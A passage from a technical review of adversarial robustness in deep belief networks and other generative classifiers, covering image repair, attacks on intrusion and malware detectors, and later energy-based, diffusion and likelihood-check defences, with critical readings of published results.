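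The covered areas were the eyes, the mouth, the nose, the top, bottom or right half of the face, or 70% of the pixels chosen at random. The model repairs such a face in four steps:

1. Set the missing pixels to zero and pass the image up through four layers.
2. Generate back down from the top features to the first hidden layer.
3. Draw the missing pixels from the Gaussian distribution above, given the first-layer units and the visible pixels, which stay unchanged.
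4. Repeat the whole pass a few times, then compute features from the repaired face and classify it.

Features from the DBN's best layer gave 82.5% accuracy on uncovered faces, compared with 80.2% for a strong method based on hand-designed filters. Ranzato and colleagues present the accuracies on covered faces as charts, which show that the DBN generally did better than that method and an SVM, even when simple interpolation had filled in the covered areas for those two methods. The DBN also gave the best overall results when the researchers covered and repaired the training faces too.

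Ranzato and colleagues gave the model the locations of the missing pixels, which makes the problem much easier than detecting damage. The comparisons they describe don't include the same DBN without the repair step, so some of its lead could come from better features, which it already had on uncovered faces.

### Pre-training or the model at work

Chu and Krzyżak contrast their result with the one on faces and conclude that the advantage of a generative model comes from reconstructing the image, not from training the classifier generatively. Two studies with different images, networks and covered areas can't establish this alone. The digit experiment is better evidence because it added a generative model to an already pre-trained network and cut its error on random white pixels by more than 60 percentage points.

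Local connections and training on damaged images also helped, but neither depends on generative training. The experiments here don't establish whether pre-training alone helps because, as in the noise tests on the spiking DBN, no MLP of the same shape was tested on the same damage.

### From random damage to chosen changes

A failure under random damage counts against a network's security. An attacker allowed to turn as many pixels white as Tang and Eliasmith did could use the same random patterns, so the standard DBN's robust accuracy under that budget is at most 20.17%. This bound is of little use for a budget of ε = 0.25, because turning a black pixel white changes its value by 1.

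Passing a random test is much weaker evidence, because the test measures how common harmful changes are, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose that for every digit, one noise pattern in a million causes a mistake. A test with one random pattern on each of 10,000 digits would probably find no mistakes, although the robust accuracy is zero. The gap between the effects of noise and attack is especially wide for small changes to every pixel, because of the alignment of signs described earlier. Training on randomly damaged images has the same limit. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images left their network almost as easy to fool as before.

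Refilling's reliability formula is better suited to large errors in a few pixels than to the small errors in every pixel that many attacks make. If the reconstruction shows a black pixel where the image has a white one, the reliability is 0 and the pixel contributes nothing. But assuming a perfect reconstruction of the original digit, a black pixel that an attacker raises to 0.25 has a reliability of 0.75, so it still contributes 0.19. A white pixel lowered to 0.75 contributes only 0.56, which makes the attacker's change larger.

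An attacker can also target the extra RBM. The RBM frees a unit only if correcting that unit lowers the free energy by more than the threshold, so a small change to each of many units may free none of them. The RBM also models all ten digits together, so moving a damaged 4 towards more probable features may turn it into a 9. Tang and Eliasmith say refilling slightly raises the error on undamaged digits because it can change one digit into another in this way.

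Filling in missing pixels, as with the faces, requires knowing which pixels to replace. An attack that changes every pixel slightly leaves no original pixels from which to infer the others.

An ordinary gradient attack could fail to make progress because the refilling network uses a threshold and random draws, so a fair test would need the methods already described for random binary units.

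## Attacks on intrusion and malware detectors

An intruder has much more to gain from evading a detector than anyone has from making a network misread a handwritten digit. Brief searches found one experiment that reports figures for a DBN intrusion detector under a gradient attack. Its results show less about DBNs than the paper's title suggests, although they look dramatic.

### A detector for connected devices

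Sharipuddin and Winanto (2024), in *Defence against adversarial attacks on IoT detection systems using deep belief network*, built a detector for the internet of things (IoT), networks of connected devices such as cameras and household appliances. They used about 2.8 million traffic records from ten files. They ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the class, and kept the top 20. Their deep belief network sorts each record into one of 34 classes.

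They then attacked the records using FGSM with ε = 0.1. Finally, they mixed attacked records with ordinary ones, trained the detector on the mixture, and tested it again. The table gives the accuracy on each file.

| File | Clean, first training | Attacked, first training | Clean, mixed training | Attacked, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 99.70% | 23% | 99.81% | 96.48% |
| 142 | 97.80% | 14% | 97.95% | 96.78% |
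| 143 | 99.57% | 46% | 99.84% | 96.59% |
| 144 | 98.08% | 36% | 98.23% | 97.22% |
| 145 | 99.89% | 5% | 99.61% | 96.74% |
| 146 | 99.50% | 21% | 99.90% | 95.85% |
| 147 | 99.14% | 36% | 98.23% | 96.64% |
| 148 | 99.87% | 7% | 99.90% | 96.70% |
| 149 | 99.80% | 8% | 99.84% | 96.40% |
| 150 | 99.84% | 12% | 99.43% | 95.36% |

In their abstract, Sharipuddin and Winanto give the accuracy under attack as "only 46%", but that is the highest accuracy among the ten files, and the average is about 21%. These figures are only upper limits on robust accuracy.

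Accuracy under attack also differs widely between files, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, while clean accuracy varies by only about two points. Each file has its own training accuracy, which suggests that a separate network was trained on each. If so, a 20-point gap between one DBN and one MLP, each trained on a single file, would be very weak evidence that the two types of network differ in robustness.

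Accuracy over 34 classes also doesn't measure how many attacks would get past the detector. Several of the classes are kinds of flooding attack, and if FGSM makes the network mistake one kind for another, the record counts as an error but the detector still raises an alarm. An attack gets past only if the network labels it benign, and the published accuracies don't separate those errors from confusion between attack classes.

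### Is it a deep belief network?

Sharipuddin and Winanto describe RBM training in general terms, but their table of settings gives none of the RBM settings that would identify the network as a DBN. It lists layers of 100, 64 and 34 units, rectified linear and sigmoid activations, 50 epochs and batches of 32 records. An ordinary MLP would have the same settings, so readers can't confirm whether the network had an RBM stage.

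The experiment also has no comparison network, so even if the detector is a genuine DBN, the results show only that FGSM can fool it. An MLP with the same layers might have been more or less robust.

Some details of the data are also wrong or unclear. One table lists ten example values in a column labelled as before the attack and ten in a column labelled as after it. In both columns, the lower five values equal the upper five plus or minus 0.1. The column headings are almost certainly wrong, with the upper rows holding the original values and the lower rows the attacked ones. As labelled, one feature would have changed by 1.40, which is 14 times the attack's limit of 0.1. With the labels corrected, the table shows FGSM working as intended.

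The same table includes original values as low as −0.34, although Sharipuddin and Winanto say they rescaled the features to run from 0 to 1. If they standardised the features instead, ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the range. A tenth of a standard deviation can be a much smaller change when a feature has a few extreme values.

The paper calls its dataset CICIoT2022 but describes 47 features and 34 classes, including benign traffic, SQL injection and Mirai, a family of malware that targets connected devices. That description better fits CICIoT2023, a later dataset from the same institute with 33 kinds of attack plus benign traffic. The paper's feature ranking contains only 46 features, so the 47th column is probably the class label. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which dataset the paper used.

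### What the retrained detector learned

After mixed training, average accuracy on attacked records rose from 21% to 96.5%, while average clean accuracy stayed at 99.3%. This result looks excellent, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

However, Sharipuddin and Winanto don't say that they made new attacks against the retrained detector. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the gradients, so it also changes which alteration to a record is most harmful. If they reused the old attacked records, the 96.5% measures how well the new detector recognises attacks designed for the old one. An attacker who computes gradients on the new detector might still fool it easily. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues avoids this problem by making new adversarial examples throughout training.

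FGSM can also leave a trace that makes its examples easy to learn. If a feature is a flag that is always 0 or 1, the attack changes a 0 to 0.1 or −0.1, which reveals both that the record was altered and in which direction. That direction is calculated using the record's correct class, so a retrained network could learn to infer the class from the pattern of shifts without becoming more resistant to attack. Sharipuddin and Winanto identify their 20 features only by number, so it's unclear whether any of them are flags.

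*A Novel Deep Learning based Model to Defend Network Intrusion Detection System*, by Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque (2023), also shows how much the choice of test matters. They trained an MLP with hidden layers of 50, 30 and 10 units on part of CICIDS2017, the dataset that Belarbi and colleagues used. The MLP classified 98.54% of clean records correctly. They attacked it with four methods, including the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) by Papernot and colleagues, which changes few features by large amounts.

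| Attack | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.95% | 98.70% |
| JSMA | 66.58% | 98.47% |
| PGD | 56.81% | 98.68% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 61.74% | 71.56% |

Roshan and colleagues' published algorithm generates attacked records from the test data and the original MLP, passes them to the retraining step, and then tests the retrained MLP on the same records. It therefore doesn't test the retrained MLP on new attacks or new records. Three of the four accuracies after retraining are above 98%, as expected from such an easy test. The accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is still lower. That attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change a record, so the 61.74% accuracy before retraining suggests that its search for changes that fool the MLP often failed.

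### When no real traffic matches the attack

A feature attack edits the row of numbers that the detector receives. A real intruder has to send traffic that produces the edited numbers, which may be impossible.

Many features depend on one another. Suppose a connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes per packet. A gradient attack might change the three features separately, to 12 packets, 4,800 bytes and an average of 520. But 4,800 bytes in 12 packets averages 400 bytes per packet, so no connection could produce this record. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) raises the same problem with packet counts and bytes-per-packet ratios, and notes that switching to a gradient-free attack doesn't solve it.

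Changing a field such as the protocol by 0.1 has no meaning in network traffic, and some combinations of TCP flags make no sense, but the classifier still accepts such inputs.

The intruder also controls only part of the record. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) divides features into three groups:

- features the attacker controls directly, such as the number of packets sent from the source
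- summary statistics the attacker can influence by repeating a behaviour over many connections
- features that the remote computer or the network determines

Its simulated attacker changes only the first group, and the program then recalculates any totals that depend on the changed values. Even then, some altered records may be impossible to produce by editing real packets.

Above all, the traffic must still do harm. A flood that sends few packets may look benign, but it no longer overwhelms its target. Timing also matters, and *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) adds that probing a detector too often can set off alerts.

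Researchers call the traffic or program the problem space and the numbers that represent it the feature space. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Pierazzi and colleagues formalised problem-space attacks with four kinds of constraint: which changes are available, whether the object keeps its meaning, whether the changes survive preprocessing, and whether the result looks plausible. They also described side-effect features, which change unintentionally when an attacker modifies an object to shift another feature. For example, adding a packet to raise the packet count also changes the byte count and the timing. These side effects can undo the benefit of the intended change.

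*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) projected altered records back onto the set of valid records, which reduced the severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%. JSMA was the most practical of the attacks because it changes only a few features.

Sharipuddin and Winanto don't describe any such constraints, so their 21% figure may overstate what an intruder could achieve with changes of that size. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, ran a similar unconstrained attack on standardised traffic features. They interpret the result as a weakness of the model and don't claim that every altered record could exist as traffic. The IoT detector's result should be interpreted the same way.

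But constraints don't make a detector safe. Roshan and colleagues cite work by Sheatsley and colleagues in which attacks on constrained data still caused misclassification rates above 95%. A real intruder also doesn't have to keep changes within ε. That limit makes sense for images because a small change to every pixel is hard to see. In *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (2023), Roshan, Zafar and Ul Haque explain that this reasoning fails for traffic, which people don't normally inspect bit by bit. A patient intruder may stretch a connection to many times its usual length, far beyond ε = 0.1. Testing with an unconstrained feature attack can therefore overestimate the danger in some respects and underestimate it in others.

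A more realistic test also alters only malicious records. Intruders can't edit other people's normal traffic, and they have no reason to turn it into a false alarm. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the changeable features of each attack record towards the average benign record and leaves benign traffic alone. It keeps the benign records in the test set because without them there could be no false alarms and precision would always be 100%. It limits the changes but does not claim that every altered record is feasible.

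### Ordinary neural detectors

Mohammadian, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani (2022), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings*, show how much the mix of records affects the attack's success rate. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units on 76 features of CICIDS2017, then attacked the 2.78 million records it had classified correctly. White-box FGSM with ε = 0.01 made it misclassify 38.22% of them.

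That overall figure combines very different rates. The attack fooled the MLP on 26.14% of benign records, 76.85% of records from one denial-of-service tool and 99.70% of port scans. The published counts for all the malicious classes add up to a rate of 88.5%. Benign records make up about 81% of all records, so they lower the overall figure. With equal numbers of benign and malicious records, the same attack on the same MLP would have given an overall figure of about 57%.

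Mohammadian and colleagues also limited the attack to particular groups of features. Changing only the 24 features of packets sent in the forward direction, from the computer that opened the connection, fooled the MLP on 17.35% of all records, or 71% of the malicious ones by the same calculation. This matters because intruders have most control over the packets they send, though these features are still linked to one another. Changing only the features based on packet headers, which are mostly flags, fooled the MLP on 0.46% of records.

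For one slow denial-of-service attack, altering the features for both directions of traffic fooled the MLP on 69.7% of records, but altering all 76 features fooled it on only 25.5%. An attacker who can alter all 76 could still choose to alter only the smaller set, so the lower rate shows that a single step was a poor attack.

### Tree-based detectors and contradictory rankings

Many intrusion detectors use a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a record by a series of threshold tests, such as whether the connection lasted longer than two seconds. The forest's output jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore create adversarial examples using a neural network and then use them against the forest.

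Two studies that did this reached opposite conclusions. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, attacked four detectors on CICIDS2017, using a separate MLP as the substitute model. Their program corrected each altered record to remove negative values, impossible flag combinations and values outside the range of the training data, and to preserve certain relationships between features. The table gives results at ε = 0.03, where the features run from 0 to 1. HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that sees only the detector's final decisions.

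| Detector | Clean | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 81.7% |
| Logistic regression | 96.1% | 74.4% | 75.4% | 90.9% |
| MLP | 98.2% | 71.0% | 35.0% | 92.1% |
| CNN | 94.1% | 72.5% | 80.5% | 83.3% |

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi conclude that the forest is stable and the MLP fragile. The PGD results support this, but the ranking reverses under HopSkipJump, where the MLP did best and the forest worst. The substitute model was an MLP, so its examples probably transferred best to another MLP. HopSkipJump was limited to a small number of steps and a sample of only 1,000 records, so the MLP's 92.1% isn't a reliable estimate of its robustness either.

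Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found the opposite on another dataset, ACI-IoT-2023. At ε = 0.01, their random forest fell from 99.98% to about 27%, while a CNN kept 95.5%. They recommend the CNN. Both teams explain their results by how a forest divides up the inputs. Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the forest's abrupt thresholds, while Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi attribute their forest's stability to the flat regions between thresholds.

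The forests may in fact have behaved the same way in both studies. Compare their accuracy with the share of benign records in each dataset:

| Test data | Forest, clean | Forest, attacked | Benign records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 99.9% | 80.5% | about 81% |
| CICIDS2018, with the forest trained on CICIDS2017 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| ACI-IoT-2023 | 99.98% | about 27% | about 27% |

In all three rows, the forest's accuracy under attack is within about a percentage point of what a detector would score by calling every record benign. In Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi's FGSM and PGD tests on CICIDS2017, it was also exactly 80.49% at all three values of ε, as expected if the forest had already stopped detecting attacks at the smallest one. The published accuracies aren't enough to confirm this, but recall for each class would show whether it happened. If so, the apparently robust forest and the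 collapsed one both missed almost every attack, and one scored higher only because a larger share of its records were benign.

The CNN's success in the second study is also doubtful. The attack used the CNN's own gradients but fooled it on few records, while the resulting examples reduced the forest's accuracy by 73 points. The CNN may be robust, but gradient masking could also produce this pattern. The table of settings for the CNN lists six fully connected layers and no convolutions, so the model may have been an MLP. The features also include each connection's identifier and timestamp. A forest can learn that particular attacks happened at particular times, and a small shift in the timestamp could then change its decision, which would be a weakness of the features as much as of the forest.

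The IoT detector's result isn't directly comparable with the others in these studies. Its 21% is lower than the 35.0% of Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi's MLP, but it was tested with 34 classes, 20 selected features, a nominal ε of 0.1 and no stated validity constraints. The MLP was tested with 78 features, ε = 0.03, a different dataset and an attack transferred from another network. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

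### Malware and false power-grid data

Programs are even harder to alter than traffic. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) studied CNNs that read a program's raw bytes. They point out that attacks designed for images don't carry over directly, because bytes have meanings. While a slight change to a pixel leaves a picture intact, changing one byte can turn one instruction into another and stop the program from working.

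Detectors that use extracted features face a simpler version of the problem. In *AdversarialDroid*, D'Ambrosio and Li propose a DBN detector for Android malware, trained to resist adversarial examples. Its input records which permissions an app uses, such as access to contacts or location, with 1 for each permission used and 0 for the rest. A suitable budget limits how many of these entries change. A budget of ε = 0.1 makes no sense here, because an app can't use a tenth of a permission. An app can request a permission it doesn't need, but removing one that its malicious function relies on would disable that function.

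D'Ambrosio and Li, citing earlier work, write that adversarial examples impair DBN malware detectors. Retraining on altered apps has the same possible weakness as retraining in the IoT experiment.

Power grids use detectors against false data injection, in which an attacker sends false measurements to mislead the grid's control systems. *A Deep Learning-Based Classification Scheme for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) uses a conditional DBN, which also takes earlier measurements into account, and considers the effect of environmental noise. Noise tests are useful because grid sensors are never exact, but they don't measure how well the detector resists adversarial attacks.

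Brief searches found no adversarial attack on a DBN detector for power grids. The nearest evidence is in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays* (Abdelsamie, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). A differential relay protects a power line by comparing the current at its two ends. The researchers used FGSM to make small changes to the measurements sent from the far end, and deep-learning detectors then accepted false data as legitimate. As with network traffic, such changes must stay consistent with measurements the attacker can't alter, which here are the currents at the near end.

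## What later generative classifiers and pre-training studies add

DBNs combine classification using a model of the inputs with generative pre-training before fine-tuning. Later research has tested these two ideas separately. Many of the newer models are much larger than DBNs and classify colour photographs, so a result applies to DBNs only if its cause is also present in them.

### Deep Bayes classifiers

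The deep Bayes classifier in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* uses a variational autoencoder instead of the RBMs in a DBN. Its encoder network turns an image into a probability distribution over a short list of hidden numbers, z, and its decoder turns z back into an image. To classify an image, the classifier draws ten values of z for each class, estimates log p(x, y) from them, and applies a softmax to the class estimates. A DBN with label units uses the same decision rule.

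The paper tested four generative versions on MNIST. Under PGD at ε = 0.3, the best version, in which z alone determines both the image and the label, kept 30.8% accuracy, while the others fell to between 5.5% and 8.9%. But a small change to the attack removed nearly all of this apparent advantage. Adding momentum to PGD, which carries over part of each previous step, cut the best version's accuracy to 5.0%.

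For photographs, the paper used only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, because two of its generative versions classified fewer than half of the images correctly with ten classes. The best version was 65.6% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.1 and 37.6% accurate under the momentum attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) found that the class scores vary so much between random draws of z that the model misclassifies the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore resubmit an image until the model gets it wrong. Trying a few thousand random changes to each digit, each no larger than ε = 0.3, brought accuracy below 50%. More draws of z would reduce the variation but slow classification.

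These digit results are fairly relevant to a DBN with label units, which uses the same data and decision rule. They suggest that such a DBN would have some resistance to small changes but little at ε = 0.3. A DBN that samples its hidden units could also share the weakness to repeated attempts, while one that passes probabilities upward would not.

### Searching for the best explanation

The encoder of a variational autoencoder is itself a network that an attacker can fool. For this reason, the analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) model in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* uses its encoders only during training. It has one variational autoencoder per digit. To classify an image, it tries 8,000 random values of z for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for class c is

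ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [−‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − D(z)] + constant,

where G_c(z) is the image that the model for class c generates from z, and D(z) is a penalty for unlikely values of z. The class with the highest score wins, after a rescaling.

This design limits how fast the decision can change as the input changes. If we ignore D(z), and the nearest "4" that the model can generate is 3 away from the input and the nearest "9" is 5 away, a change shorter than 1 can't bring the "9" closer than the "4", because the first distance stays below 4 and the second stays above 4. The full version of this argument shows that an attacker needs an average change of at least 0.69 in Euclidean length, provided the search always finds the best z.

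Each model was tested against many attacks, and a digit counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. The table gives the resulting accuracies under three budgets.

| Model | Unaltered digits | Euclidean length 1.5 | Every pixel by 0.3 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| CNN with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
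| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS with pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS did very well against attacks that changed only a few pixels or that limited the Euclidean length of the change. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, its accuracy was only 8%. Rounding the pixels raised this to 77%, but rounding alone also raised the CNN's accuracy from 0% to 64%.

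An attacker can't easily compute gradients through the search for z, and the paper concedes that this may favour ABS, even though one of the attacks it used was designed for that model. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) treats the result as proof that generative classifiers can be very robust, and mentions no attack that lowered ABS's robustness.

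Little of this robustness would probably carry over to a DBN, because its upward pass does the same job as the encoder that ABS avoids, and nothing in it compares the input with the best image each class could generate. ABS also has trouble with images other than digits. In a preliminary test, it classified only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Joint energy-based models

The closest modern relatives of free-energy classification are joint energy-based models (JEMs), due to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They treat the logits z_y(x) of an ordinary classifier as negative energies:

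p(x, y) = e^(z_y(x)) / Z and p(x) = Σ_y e^(z_y(x)) / Z.

The class probabilities remain the usual softmax. An RBM with label units is the special case z_y = −F(v, y). Training maximises log p(y | x) + log p(x), much like Larochelle and Bengio's hybrid objective for RBMs. For the second term, Grathwohl and colleagues use persistent contrastive divergence, but update the chains with noisy gradient steps on the energy instead of Gibbs sampling.

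Their JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same network trained only on labels. They also tried refining each image before classification by moving it one or ten steps towards higher probability. They attacked 300 images using PGD with 20 restarts, computing gradients through the refinement and averaging over its random noise. They concluded that JEM was considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier and that refinement helped further, though adversarial training was better at many perturbation limits.

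Much of this robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reduced the accuracy of JEM with ten refinement steps from the reported 47.6% to 9.92%. Without refinement, accuracy fell from 19.8% to 6.36%. Random noise can't explain this second drop, because JEM is deterministic without refinement. Sample size can't explain it either, because 300 images give a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The same attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

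*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reported almost the same result in a separate test, with JEM scoring 6.11% under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Combining JEM with adversarial training raised this to 30.55% but lowered clean accuracy to 85.16%. IGEBM, an older energy-based model, scored 32.19% under the same attack. It is trained to model the images of each class, with no term that directly rewards correct labels. IGEBM classified only 45.06% of unaltered images correctly, so it kept about 71% of its clean accuracy, whereas JEM kept about 7%. This hints that purely generative training resists attack better than hybrid training, but with much lower clean accuracy. However, 20 steps of PGD are a modest test, and IGEBM might do worse under AutoAttack.

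*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) also finds JEMs more robust than standard classifiers but still well behind adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training can also help generative classifiers. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) used it to train a density model for each class. The resulting classifier was about as robust as an adversarially trained softmax classifier to perturbations up to the size used in training, and much more robust to larger ones.

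JEM uses the same decision rule as an RBM and is trained in a similar way, so its results are strong evidence that free energy alone does not give much protection. A DBN might do better on digits than JEM does on photographs. But fine-tuning a DBN no longer trains its model of the inputs, so there is less reason to expect robustness from it than from JEM.

### Dense associative memory

Another energy-based model comes with a robustness claim in its title, *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017), by Krotov and Hopfield. A dense associative memory stores patterns ξ_j and gives a state v the energy

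E(v) = −Σ_j f(ξ_j · v), where f(a) = aⁿ for positive a and 0 otherwise.

Part of v can hold a label, and the network classifies an image by finding the label with the lowest energy. When the power n is small, many stored patterns contribute to the decision, each acting like a feature. When n is large, the best-matching pattern dominates, so classification is more like comparing the image with prototypes.

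The free energy of an RBM has the same form apart from its bias terms, with f(a) = log(1 + eᵃ). This function grows only linearly for large a, so a single matching pattern doesn't dominate as it does when n is large. The robustness claim is about networks with large n, so it gives no reason to expect an RBM to resist attack.

The evidence for the claim is also limited. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) describes an experiment that adjusted random noise until a network became extremely confident in a class, which produced images people could recognise as that class. Networks with large n also resisted adversarial examples made against networks with smaller n, but were still fooled by examples made against them directly, as a white-box attacker would do. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls the claims empirically unsupported. A review, *Memory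 as an Energy Landscape* (2026), warns against extending the claims to other networks merely because they have steep activation functions.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) studies its use as a generative classifier. In the basic version, a program adds noise to the image, uses the model to remove it once under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error. A diffusion model can also act as a purifier, which adds noise to an image and removes it before an ordinary classifier is applied to the result.

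Better attacks have undermined claims that purifiers are robust. Early attacks were often too weak because purifiers use fresh random noise each time and computing gradients through all their steps takes a lot of computation. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robust accuracy was only 16.8% when the noise was held fixed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness as a strength of generative diffusion classifiers, but notes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, rely on adversarial training.

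We can learn little about DBNs from either use, because a DBN classifies in a single upward pass. A purifier is closer to the autoencoder that Gu and Rigazio put in front of their classifiers, or to the refilling of hidden units in damaged digits.

### Rejecting implausible inputs

A generative model that gets the label wrong might still detect that the input is unusual. A detector can reject inputs with a low probability, or high free energy. It can also reconstruct each input and reject it if the reconstruction differs too much from the original.

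*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* tried three rules, with thresholds that rejected 5% of clean training images:

- Reject an image with a low p(x).
- Reject an image with a low p(x, y) for the predicted label y.
- Reject an image whose class probabilities differ greatly from those typical of the predicted class.

On MNIST, the rules detected FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 and above. On images of aeroplanes and frogs, the first two rules missed successful attacks at ε = 0.1, although people could see the changes.

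Low probability can be a poor sign that an image is unusual, even when nobody has altered the image. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a model that computes exact probabilities, after training it on CIFAR-10. It gave a random photograph of a house number a higher probability than a random CIFAR-10 image about 95% of the time. JEM gave the CIFAR-10 image the higher probability in 67% of such pairs.

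Defences based on reconstruction can also fail. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* lists MagNet, which repairs or rejects images according to their distance from normal data, among the defences that proved ineffective. The paper explains that many adversarial examples still look like normal data and that the underlying classifier is as easy to fool as before.

### Attacking the label and the check together

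Since the free energy is differentiable, an attacker can lower the margin m and keep the free energy F below the rejection threshold T in one search, by minimising

m(x′) + λ·max(0, F(x′) − T).

λ weights the second term, which is zero once the input passes the check. To attack a reconstruction check, the attacker replaces F with the reconstruction error, which is also differentiable if the network passes probabilities up and down.

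The attacker can also copy the class scores, or logits, of a genuine input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* did this to a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. The detector's inventors had reported catching 71.4% of attacks. The new attack altered an image until its logits matched those of a real image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these examples, and a more elaborate version of it caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the examples.

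Fetaya and colleagues attacked both the predicted label and the likelihood check of two Glow-based classifiers. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, at most 6% of attempts on CIFAR-10 succeeded without detection. They then tried the boundary attack, which needs no gradients and instead starts from a real image of another class, moving it towards the image under attack while keeping the wrong label. Every attempt succeeded undetected on CIFAR-10, but none did on MNIST.

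The cause is what the models learned about images between the classes. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed the check, although the threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of real test images. On MNIST, only 0.5% of pairs passed at every proportion. With photographic backgrounds behind the digits, the classifier was still 98% accurate, but the likelihoods of blends behaved as they did on CIFAR-10. The backgrounds contain far more detail than the digit, so the likelihood depends mostly on details unrelated to the class.

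A model with ten classes gives a label 99.999% probability if that label's log-probability is about 14 nats higher than each of the others. The log-probability of a photograph runs into thousands of nats and varies greatly between photographs, so a 14-nat loss from a wrong label goes unnoticed. Salakhutdinov and Murray's best DBNs gave test digits an average log-probability of about −86 nats, so a 14-nat loss is much more noticeable for those images.

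### Why a good model can't guarantee detection

Fetaya and colleagues also prove that even a nearly perfect generative classifier can have adversarial examples that a likelihood check misses. Their counterexample has two classes. Suppose inputs have 784 features. Nearly all class A inputs lie in a shell between distances 1 and 1.1 from the origin, and one in a thousand lies in the ball inside the shell. Class B inputs lie farther out, except for one in a million that also lies in the ball.

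A model could match class B exactly but spread class A evenly over the ball and the shell. In 784 dimensions, the ball contains only about 4 × 10⁻³³ of their combined volume. The model therefore gives class A almost no probability inside the ball and labels everything there as B, although most inputs there are really A. An attacker can move any class A input from the shell into the ball with a change of length at most 0.1. This flips the label and raises the model's probability for the input, so a likelihood check can't detect the attack.

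Nearly half of all inputs are open to this attack, even though the model's average log-probability is only about 0.03 nats below that of the true distribution, a far smaller error than any DBN is likely to achieve. The example shows that a close fit doesn't guarantee that attacks can be detected, though it doesn't show that real digits have this structure.

For a DBN, a free-energy check looks most promising on simple images such as digits. A designer can test whether it suits other data with little effort by blending pairs of inputs from different classes and measuring the free energy of the blends. If blends of normal and malicious network traffic have a free energy as low as real records, the check probably offers little protection. A higher free energy for the blends is weaker evidence that the check works, because many blended records could not occur in real traffic anyway.

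Fine-tuning a DBN is also a problem, because the check must then use a copy of the RBMs from before fine-tuning. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* points out that a separate generative model may rely on very different features from the classifier's, and so miss changes that fool the classifier.

### Ordinary and adversarial pre-training

Pre-training can help a classifier resist attack, but the best-tested result comes from a kind of pre-training that DBNs don't use. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports that pre-training improves robustness even where it doesn't improve ordinary accuracy. The largest gain, about ten percentage points over the previous best, came from adversarial pre-training, in which the network learns to resist adversarial examples during the first stage.

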